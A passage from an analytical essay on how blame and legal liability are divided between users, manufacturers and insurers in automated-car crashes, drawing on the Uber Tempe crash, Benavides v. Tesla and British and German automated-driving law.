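Public opinion has some effect on what users owe other people, because the standard of care for someone supervising an automated car depends partly on what road users expect of one another. A supervisor who falls short of a reasonable expectation may deserve blame for it. But an expectation is not reasonable if hardly anyone can meet it, no matter how many people share it.

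Public opinion matters in court because juries are drawn from the public. Awad and Levine expect jurors to be too lenient towards manufacturers when both the user and the car have failed, which would give manufacturers too little reason to improve their cars. They compare this with the time before the 1960s, when people blamed crashes on bad driving and manufacturers were seldom liable for injuries to a car's occupants. Manufacturers improved their designs only after regulation introduced *crashworthiness*, the idea that a car should limit injuries to its occupants in a crash. Awad and Levine suggest that federal safety rules may work better for automated cars than standards set by jury verdicts.

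Their own data are a weak basis for this prediction. Of the five samples, the representative one is most like a jury pool, and its gap was only 2.6 points. Participants also made their ratings alone after reading a short story, whereas jurors hear both sides and discuss the case. Awad and Levine reply that biases still affect verdicts despite expert witnesses and careful instructions. Jurors do sometimes hold the manufacturer responsible, as when a Florida jury assigned Tesla part of the fault for a fatal crash in Key Largo.

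Jurors may also have to judge cases that these studies did not cover, such as a user who had chosen a brisk driving mode, or a car that passed a cyclist too closely without breaking any clear rule. We don't know whether people would treat the choice of mode as the user's mistake, or how much less they would then blame the manufacturer.

Blame can also affect how people drive. Awad and Levine worry that drivers might learn to shift blame to the machine, for instance by not correcting it when it wrongly overrides them. In Study 1, a driver in that position got only 19.3 points of blame, and the machine got 83.9. The story did not say whether the driver could have steered back, and a driver who could have but didn't would deserve far more blame than that.

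A trial can at least give jurors information that the people who judged Robyn lacked. An expert witness can explain how long takeovers usually take and how supervising a car affects attention. Beckers and colleagues do not know whether this would change people's judgments. Researchers could test this by giving the same case to two groups of mock jurors and telling only one group how quickly attentive drivers react.

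## What investigators, prosecutors and juries decided in real crashes

After a real crash, someone has to establish the facts that a researcher would simply give to mock jurors. Crash investigators look for causes to prevent future crashes, while a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person committed a crime. In a civil suit, a jury decides who pays and may have to assign each party a percentage of the fault. Their conclusions about the same crash can therefore differ without contradicting each other.

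### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, well away from the nearest crosswalk. The software could do all the driving on a fixed route. But Uber required the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, so she was a driver in the loop, like the user of a partially automated car.

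The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and treated her as stationary |
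| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and then predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around her, and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
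| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to look out for them.

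Uber deliberately included the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. If, after the pause, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a collision, the car would not brake hard to soften the impact.

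Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### The operator and her employer

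Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the impact. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. A television show was streaming on her account during the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which was part of her job, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that point.

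Uber had made such a lapse more likely. When Vasquez began her training, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A new tablet made the recording simpler, but the operator now had to look away from the road to use it. A second person could also have spotted a danger or reminded the first to pay attention.

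Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had given her an award for her work a few months earlier.

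The NTSB concluded that the *probable cause* of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency
- Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while drugs impaired her judgment
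- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in an added statement. He wrote that both Vasquez and Uber had shown automation complacency, Uber by dropping the second person because everything was going so well.

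### Would watching the road have saved Herzberg?

The road curved before the crash site, so even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the car came out of the curve, 243 feet away and 3.9 seconds before impact. From there nothing blocked the view, and investigators who visited at night found the street lighting good enough to see her. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time.

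That is less than the 2.2 seconds the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives for an urgent situation without a warning. But the NTSB's figure seems too low. The NTSB apparently subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time available, although a car covers less ground while it is slowing down. With the braking force that police measured, the car would have needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph. It could therefore have travelled at that speed for another 2.7 seconds, or 173 feet, before braking. The average supervisor would have had about half a second to spare. A slightly slower supervisor would still have reduced the force of the impact and might have given Herzberg time to get out of the way.

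Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, doubts that watching the road would have helped. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but thinks that its conclusion contradicts it. The NTSB explained that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation, and then named the person whom Uber had given this task as the probable cause. His main arguments are these:

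1. Uber and Herzberg had far better opportunities to prevent the crash. Uber had plenty of time and money to design a safer test, and Herzberg could have waited for a gap in the traffic. Vasquez had a few seconds at most.
2. Vasquez looked away because 72 uneventful laps had taught her that nothing would happen. Anyone in her position would have become less vigilant.
3. By "probable cause", the NTSB apparently means the last cause before the crash. But Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure also came just before it.
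4. Very few supervisors would have avoided the collision even with their eyes on the road, because Herzberg wore dark clothes, came from the side and did something unexpected, and because supervising makes people slow to respond.

Green concludes that prosecutors should not have charged Vasquez. He is right that the NTSB's "probable cause" is a poor guide to blame. He also cites a review of 27 NTSB investigations. The agency named a human cause in 26 of them, which suggests that it may too readily name the person closest to the accident.

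Green's first argument shows that Uber deserves a lot of blame, but it does not clear Vasquez. She may have had a good enough chance to prevent the crash, even if someone else may have had a better one. The second argument explains why a supervisor's mind would wander, but it is a weaker excuse for streaming a show for the whole trip. Green also expects the car to request a takeover in good time, as a Level 3 car would, whereas Vasquez's job was to watch without waiting for a request. He goes too far in saying that the NTSB did not mention the software's failure. The NTSB left it out of the list of contributing factors, but in several findings it criticised how the software classified Herzberg and how Uber had limited the software's braking.

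The fourth argument matters most, because if it is correct, Vasquez's inattention did not cause the death. But Green is inconsistent, writing in his overview that *some* normal drivers would have hit Herzberg and in his conclusions that "many or most" would have. If only some would have, an attentive supervisor would probably have saved her. Still, half a second is a small margin on a dark road, so it is reasonable to doubt that an attentive supervisor would have reacted in time. Vasquez was clearly at fault for not watching, and her inattention probably caused Herzberg's death, but a homicide conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

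### From homicide to endangerment

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. In fact, Uber had also given her the second operator's job, though nothing suggests that she was doing it just before the crash.

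Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. This differs from what she had told the NTSB. The lawyers also argued that Uber should share the blame because sending her out without a second employee had made a crash inevitable.

In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The offence is a felony that the court can reduce to a misdemeanour if she completes her probation.

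Endangerment means recklessly putting someone at risk, so the state did not have to prove that Vasquez's inattention killed Herzberg. The charge fits the evidence better than homicide does. It also avoids the "moral defamation" that worried Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, because Vasquez clearly did put people at risk. But prosecutors may have accepted the plea bargain for other reasons. Because there was no trial, no jury heard Green's doubts about whether Vasquez could have stopped, or decided which phone she was looking at.

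Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber, though not necessarily because they thought the company had done nothing wrong. Its failings involved many people over many months, which makes them hard to fit into a homicide charge, whereas a video showed Vasquez looking down. She is the best-known example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, even though she was partly to blame.

### Key Largo: a third of the fault

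A crash the next year led to a jury trial. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph, according to Electrek. It went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to it. She died, and he was badly hurt.

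McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. Their case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, led to the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent.

Tesla has to pay compensation only for its 33% share of the fault, which came to $42.6 million ($19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo). The jury must therefore have valued the total harm at about $129 million (42.6 ÷ 0.33). It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant for its own conduct and so are not calculated as a share of the total harm. In all, Tesla owed about $243 million.

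The percentages divide the damages but don't measure how much blame each party deserves. They have to add up to 100, so the worse the jury thought Tesla's conduct was, the less fault it could assign to McGee. Morally, McGee's choice to bend down at 62 mph was equally reckless whatever Tesla had done.

Tesla's advertising is one possible reason to hold the company responsible for a driver who was looking for his phone. Before the trial, the judge issued a 70-page opinion that allowed the case to go to a jury. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video, which said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

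The design of the car is another answer. *Benavides v. Tesla*, written from the defence side by the law firm Wood Smith Henning & Berman, describes arguments about what ordinary consumers expect and about safer alternatives. For example, Tesla could have limited Autopilot more strictly to the kinds of road it was designed for. If Autopilot had not worked on that road, McGee would have known that he was driving and might have left the phone on the floor. But people also reach for phones in ordinary cars, so we can't be sure.

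The judge excluded most evidence about other Tesla crashes because it might unfairly prejudice jurors, and admitted only evidence about a few that closely resembled this one. The jury therefore saw little of how people generally use Autopilot. Excluding the rest was fair to a defendant on trial for one crash, but it makes the verdict less informative about what Tesla should have known from the other crashes.

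### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to set the verdict aside, but she refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court (No. 26-10858).

Tesla mainly argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash, according to Curley (2026) in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. It has also said that McGee overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. It argues that carmakers do not "insure the world against harm" from reckless drivers, and that it should pay no punitive damages.

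Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence that defects led to the crash and that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

These positions are more compatible than they sound. A driver can be reckless partly because of what a company has told him, and a reckless driver and a poor design can both contribute to a crash. Tesla needs to show that its design and advertising made no difference. Its best evidence is that the driver was pressing the accelerator, because a driver doing that is not simply letting the car drive itself.

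Several outside groups have supported Tesla:

- The Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief in July, argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), one of its lawyers stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible.
- Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce object to a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarizes their brief.
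- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The foundation's point about the driver is weak. McGee's larger share of the fault reduced the compensation that Tesla owes, but punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved. A company that knowingly misleads its customers may deserve punishment even if they are mostly to blame for their crashes, though whether Tesla's conduct was that bad is a separate question. The objection based on the limit of three times the compensation is more technical. Applying that limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million without changing the jury's view of who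 was at fault.

In November 2026 the appeal was still pending. A ruling that the punitive damages were too high would leave the 67–33 split in place, but a ruling that McGee was the only legal cause would remove Tesla's share.

### Gardena and Katy

In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, California, and hit another car, killing two people. In 2022 prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. NHPR describes this as probably the first felony case against someone who was using a partially automated system. Riad pleaded no contest and received probation. As in Tempe, no jury decided how much of the fault belonged to the automation.

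In the Katy crash, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the automation, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. This confirmed what the sheriff's office and Tesla had said about the accelerator.

We still need to know why the driver pressed the accelerator. Mistaking it for the brake is a terrible error, but flooring it on purpose is taking an obvious risk, and that difference may decide a manslaughter case. The family's claim that Tesla's design was defective may survive the finding if they can show that a safer car would have ignored the pedal or braked for the house.

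### What each user could have done

| Crash | What the user did | What would have helped | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Looked down for five of the last six seconds | Watching the road, probably | Plea to endangerment, and no charge against Uber |
| Key Largo | Bent down to find a phone | Braking for the stop sign and light | Driver settled, and jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible |
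| Gardena | Let the car run a red light | Braking for the light | No-contest plea and probation |
| Katy | Pressed the accelerator fully | Releasing the pedal | Manslaughter charge and civil suit |

The Katy driver had the most direct control, because his own foot made the car accelerate. At the two junctions, the drivers had to correct a mistake, but the traffic rules would have helped them notice it. A car travelling at 62 mph has to start slowing about 129 m before a stop sign if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, but can stop in 48 m if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. An attentive user who sees that the car has not begun to slow at 129 m therefore has 81 m, or about 2.9 seconds, to react before hard braking must begin. That is more than the 2.2 seconds people need on average in an urgent situation.

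Vasquez's position was harder. She would have had about 2.7 seconds, and there was no light or sign to show that the car should be slowing down. She had to see Herzberg and realise that the car had not reacted. But she was the only one of the four paid to watch the road, and she had trained for several weeks to do it.

The outcomes don't follow how much control the users had. Vasquez and McGee both looked away because of a phone, and someone died in each crash. Arizona prosecuted Vasquez but not Uber, while in Florida the victims' side settled with McGee and won a verdict against Tesla. The Florida jury could consider Tesla's part because the lawsuit was about it. The judge who sentenced Vasquez could take Uber's failings into account but could not sentence Uber.

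### Decisions that no court has examined

None of these cases raised an open question about what the car should have done. The cars in Key Largo and Gardena broke clear rules, and nobody defended what they did. In Katy, the dispute is about a pedal. Even in Tempe, where Herzberg was legally supposed to give way, no one argued that the car should have kept going, because Arizona law required drivers to take due care not to hit pedestrians.

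Uber did make one choice in advance that traffic rules leave open, which was how sure the software had to be before it braked hard. A car that brakes hard at false alarms may cause rear-end collisions, while one that waits for certainty may hit someone. Uber chose to have the software wait one second, and then relied on an operator who got no alert. Vasquez, the operator, had no part in that choice and could do little once it took effect, 1.2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB criticised the choice, but no court had to decide whether it was reasonable, since prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

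The car's software had also generated a plan, 1.5 seconds before the impact, to steer past Herzberg. Even an attentive operator could not have known about this plan, but a person walking into the road was reason enough to brake.

The NTSB's report mentions one incident that comes closer to an open decision. During earlier testing, a vehicle came towards an Uber test car in the same lane. The operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car. Philosophers argue about this kind of choice between two collisions. The operator damaged property rather than risk a head-on crash, as the German Ethics Commission would have wanted. The report lists the incident only as one of 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's automated test cars between September 2016 and the fatal crash.

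If a case about an open decision reached a jury, *Benavides* suggests how the arguments might go. The injured cyclist's lawyers would probably argue that a safer design was feasible, such as a setting that always leaves 1.5 m. The manufacturer would reply that the user had chosen the brisk mode and was supposed to be watching. The jury could divide the fault by percentage between the manufacturer and the user. But without a broken rule, it would first have to decide how close was too close, which the Florida jury did not have to do.

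### The cases that disappear

A company can prevent a verdict by settling, and Tesla has often done so since losing in Florida. By February 2026 it had settled at least four more lawsuits over Autopilot crashes, according to an Electrek count cited by Jalopnik. In June it settled a case over a pedestrian's death that involved FSD.

Another settlement followed in September, and its terms are confidential. At about four in the morning on 18 February 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was travelling on Autopilot at about 70 mph on a California interstate when his Tesla hit a fire truck parked across the road to protect the scene of an earlier crash. He died, and his brother Caleb was seriously injured. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, describes the lawsuit. In May 2025 the judge dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed information,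 but let the plaintiffs pursue their claim that the company had fraudulently misrepresented Autopilot. According to the report, he found the name itself misleading.

IT之家 attributes the settlement to this ruling and sees a pattern of settling shortly before trial. The ruling may well have worried Tesla, but a settlement doesn't show that a company was at fault. Tesla might have wanted to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the small chance of another enormous verdict. The plaintiffs might have wanted money now rather than years of appeals. We can conclude only that both sides preferred a guaranteed result to a jury's decision.

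Tesla's settlements make the remaining verdicts a poor sample. If Tesla settles the cases it is most likely to lose, the verdicts will make it look less responsible for crashes than it usually is. If it settles mainly to avoid very large awards, the bias may be different. The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell which cases were strong.

Prosecutors also tend to choose cases they can probably win, such as those with a video of someone looking away or a car that ran a red light. They have little reason to charge a user who was watching closely and reacted half a second too late. It is right not to charge such users, but as a result criminal cases seldom test how much we can expect of an attentive person. For example, if police decide that the driver in the Vallejo crash did nothing wrong, experts will not argue at a trial about whether anyone could have done better than the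 car, which braked and swerved before it hit the man.

A close pass is even less likely to reach a court, because most leave the cyclist frightened but unhurt. If the cyclist is injured, the police may find no broken rule, and the user can truthfully say that the car was steering. A lawsuit would need the car's data and an expert who can explain why the car passed at that distance, and the expense is hard to justify unless the injuries are severe. The manufacturer could then settle, and the passing distance it had chosen might never become public.

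A jury in the Mendoza case would have had to consider directly what Mendoza believed Autopilot could do. He died in the crash, so his lawyers would have had to show this from other evidence, while Tesla could have pointed to its warnings. No jury will now decide whether he had been misled or had simply stopped watching.

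## How the law divides responsibility in advance

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided responsibility after a crash, but legislators have to divide it beforehand, for every user of every car. Their statutes show which divisions a legislature could define and pass, but not whether those divisions are fair. Many of the rules below have had little or no use so far.

Traffic law traditionally assumes that every car has a driver. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that many countries have joined, requires one for every moving vehicle. In 2014 the United Nations took a first step towards changing this with an amendment to the convention. According to DPMA, the German patent office, the amendment allows systems that influence how a car drives if they meet UN technical rules or if the driver can override them or switch them off at any time. It took effect for Germany in March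 2016. A later amendment, Article 34bis, which took effect in July 2022, lets a country treat an automated driving system as meeting the driver requirement if the system complies with that country's laws.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects users only in cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. The Act requires such a car to be able to travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it or the road "with a view to immediate intervention", which rules out partial automation. Each authorised car must also have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which could be the manufacturer. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* describes this entity as responsible for how the car drives.

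A *user-in-charge* is someone in the car who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because an authorised feature is engaged. This person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, for example if it runs a red light.

But the user still counts as the driver for other purposes and keeps several duties:

- The user must be fit and qualified to drive, because the immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications. Someone who is drunk can still be guilty of an offence.
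- The user answers for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is parked if he or she walks away from it.
- The user must not tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it has no authorisation to.
- The user must take control when the car issues a *transition demand*, the Act's term for a takeover request. The time allowed for this is the *transition period*.

The Act leaves the length of the transition period to requirements written by the government. These must make it long enough, as far as is reasonably practicable, for the user both to prepare to take control and to take it. Users, including those with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand. During the transition period, the car must keep driving safely and legally. It must give another alert when time runs out and deal safely with a user who has not responded.

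Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the government still has to put much of it into effect through regulations. Carrilho's summary for Net Zero Compare, updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the target. It therefore seems that no user has yet been able to rely on the immunity.

### Insurers pay first

The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* provides for compensation, which immunity from prosecution does not. Its main rule on liability has been in force since April 2021. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer has to pay for the damage, and an injured cyclist does not need to show that the user or the manufacturer was negligent. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018), the human driver can claim too, and the insurer can then try to recover its money from anyone else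 who was liable, for instance under product liability law.

People who contributed to their own injuries receive less compensation. Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* explains that this *contributory negligence* can also reduce what the user in charge of the car gets. If the cyclist's injuries are worth £200,000 and the user's £40,000, and the user was 25 percent responsible for the crash, the user gets £30,000 but the cyclist still gets the full £200,000. Her compensation would be reduced only if she was partly at fault, for example for riding without lights.

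This arrangement is close to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's Scenario A, in which users share the costs of crashes through a tax or insurance. But here the insurer can seek repayment from a manufacturer whose car was defective, so careful users don't have to keep paying for bad software.

### Germany's driver who may look away

Germany acted earlier. According to the Library of Congress (2021), it amended its Road Traffic Act in June 2017 so that drivers could hand control to an automated system on public roads. Under the current text of that act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, the person who switches on the automation is still the driver but may turn away from the traffic and the controls. He or she must stay alert enough to take over immediately in two situations:

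1. The car asks.
2. The driver notices, or should notice because it is obvious, that the conditions for using the automation no longer hold.

The federal government (Bundesregierung) explains in its *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021) that "immediately" means without culpable delay, which courts have to judge case by case. It adds that driver-assistance systems do not qualify, so looking away in a partially automated car can still count as negligence. An amendment in 2026 simplified the terminology but left the driver's duties the same as in the earlier wording, which Haufe reproduces.

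The car's *keeper*, usually its owner, is liable for the damage it causes whether or not the driver was at fault, and a software failure is normally no excuse, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explain in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026). Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The driver is also liable if he or she was at fault, which the law presumes unless the driver shows that he or she took proper care. The car has to record when the automation was on and when it requested a takeover, which should help drivers show this.

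Few people have used these rules, which allow users to look away from the road. When the government reviewed them in 2021, it knew of no application to approve such a car. Mercedes-Benz and BMW later obtained approvals, but announced in early 2026 that they would drop their Level 3 systems because of high costs and low demand.

### A supervisor outside the car

In 2021 Germany added rules for cars that need no driver within an approved area. Each car has a *technical supervisor*, who can switch off the automation from outside and approve manoeuvres but does not have to watch the car all the time.

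The supervisor's main task is to decide whether the car may break a traffic rule. When the car can continue only by breaking one, for example by crossing a solid line to get around a parked van, it must stop in as safe a place as possible and turn on its hazard lights. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the situation. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger road safety. The car must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would put people at risk. Because the car is standing still, the supervisor has far more than 1.3 seconds to decide.

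The people in the car are passengers. They can switch off the automation, which makes the car stop safely, but the statute gives the duties to the keeper, the supervisor and the manufacturer. Supervisors are liable if they negligently fail to carry out their duties, and the law does not presume that they were at fault.

The supervisor could become the new moral crumple zone, since he or she is one identifiable person in a system that others designed. The condition about the data offers some protection, because the supervisor does not have to approve a manoeuvre without enough information to judge it. Britain gives a comparable role to a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys without a user-in-charge. If the operator is a company, it is harder to blame one employee for poor staffing, as arguably happened in Tempe.

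### The American driver keeps the old duties

In the United States, a user of partial automation has the duties of an ordinary driver. The states write the traffic laws, and the German federal government found that the US federal policy papers of 2016 to 2020 were voluntary guidelines. It also cites a 2020 NHTSA statement that every automated car on sale needed an attentive driver who could intervene at any time.

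This model requires no new legal category, and it suits cars that need supervision. In Gardena, Riad faced the same kind of charge as a driver who runs a red light in an ordinary car. The manufacturer's share of responsibility usually comes up only if somebody sues, as in *Benavides*.

### One collision at three moments

In the earlier example, a car passes too close to a cyclist beside a parked van and hits her. Here, the car is assumed to have an approved system in Britain and Germany that lets the user read a book, and to be partially automated in the US. A sensor begins to fail, and the car signals the user to take over. In Britain the transition period is ten seconds, a figure chosen only for this example.

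| When the car hits the cyclist | Britain | Germany (2017 rules) | US (partial automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any request | User is immune | User is at fault only if it was obvious that the conditions for using the automation no longer held | User should have been watching |
| Four seconds after the request | User is still immune | User is at fault if he or she delayed culpably | Same duty, but the user has had a warning |
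| Twelve seconds after the request, with no response | User loses the immunity, unless the car failed to deal safely with the missed takeover | User has probably delayed culpably | Same duty, and the user has ignored a warning |

The table leaves out the insurers. In Britain and Germany, they would pay the cyclist at all three moments, at least if the car was still driving itself. In the US, her compensation may depend more on who she can prove was at fault.

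The British user in the last row is better protected than it seems. The car must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and hitting a cyclist suggests that it did not. If the user produces enough evidence of the car's failure, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Even without the immunity, the user is not automatically guilty of everything the car does, because the court treats him or her like a driver who behaved in the same way, in this case by reading a book for twelve seconds after an alarm.

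Suppose the British user puts down the book and grabs the wheel one second before the collision, but still hits the cyclist. The user is no longer the user-in-charge, since that requires not controlling the car. Parliament nevertheless preserved the immunity if the collision results from something the car did earlier, unless the user's own driving also contributed by falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances", which include having had one second to act. Without this rule, users would be legally safer if they didn't try to prevent the collision.

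The user has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had run out. That could be difficult if the company holds the car's records and is slow to release them. The government may require self-driving entities to share information with insurers and public authorities, but whether an accused user can get the data in time will depend on the details.

### Who answers for the close pass?

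Whether the user should have taken over is a separate question from who is responsible for the car's decision to leave the cyclist so little room.

In Britain, the self-driving entity, the company behind an authorised car, is mainly responsible for how the car drives itself. The transport minister must write safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. The minister must consult businesses, road users and safety groups, and Parliament must approve the principles before the government can authorise any car. This goes some way towards what Reed and colleagues wanted, which was for elected politicians to answer for such decisions. But an engineer cannot work out from a general safety standard how many centimetres a car should leave when passing someone, so the company still chooses. The government can suspend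 or withdraw its authorisation if the car commits a traffic infraction or no longer meets the test for authorisation. A user who misses the transition demand may be responsible for not taking over, but that doesn't make the user responsible for how closely the car passed.

Germany's 2017 rules require the manufacturer to declare that its car can obey traffic law. This declaration helps little when traffic law does not settle what the car should do. In practice, the manufacturer makes that decision, the keeper's insurer pays, and a product liability claim may move the cost back to the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describe the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers as the biggest problem still to solve.

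The 2021 law goes further for driverless cars, because legislators made some of the decisions themselves. If harm is unavoidable, the car must give human life priority over everything else. If it must endanger one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The Ethics Commission had proposed much the same in 2017. The provision leaves open whether the number of people at risk matters, and the Commission was also partly divided on this.

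The law lets the supervisor decide when breaking a traffic rule is justified, but leaves everyday discretion to the software. A car behind the cyclist can lawfully wait, so it has no reason to call the supervisor. If it squeezes past instead, nobody outside the car will have approved the pass. The cyclist may still find out what happened, because the keeper of a driverless car must store data on accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves or lane changes, and the cyclist can demand the data she needs for her claim.

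In the US, the user is legally the driver, so they are the first person held responsible for an open decision, even if the software made it. This is hard to justify when the user had only 1.3 seconds to correct the decision, but easier when they had chosen a brisk driving mode.

### Does immunity make users careless?

If users cannot be punished for how the car drives, they have less reason to watch it. British law therefore requires the car to be safe without anyone watching, and a government that authorises a car on this basis has little reason to object if the user reads. The user must still stay sober and respond to demands to take over, but the incentive to be careful moves to the company, which has more control over how the car drives.

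This doesn't cover a user who happens to be looking. Suppose the user sees four seconds in advance that the car is about to hit the cyclist, could easily brake, and does nothing. None of the listed exceptions to the immunity seems to apply. The user would deserve blame, having had both knowledge and control, but would probably have committed no driving offence. German law does not clearly cover the case either, because the duty to take over without a request depends on whether the conditions for using the automation still hold, and they may hold even while the car makes a bad decision.

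Parliament could have added a duty to act on any danger the user notices, but courts would then have to establish what the user saw. Someone who glanced up from a book would also risk prosecution, while someone who kept reading would not. Leaving this gap in the criminal law is reasonable, as long as nobody takes immunity from prosecution to mean that the user is blameless.

### How long is long enough?

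A short transition period could bring back the unfair blame that the immunity is supposed to prevent. If the government allowed three seconds, an average user would only just have started to steer or brake, and many people with a device in their hands would be too late even though they were allowed to hold it.

The Act helps users by requiring the period to cover preparing to take control as well as taking it. The duty to deal safely with a missed takeover helps even more, because it still protects users if the period is too short. But the government only has to secure these things as far as it considers reasonably practicable. If the regulations count an emergency stop in a live lane as dealing safely with the situation, a slow user could still be held responsible for a resulting crash.

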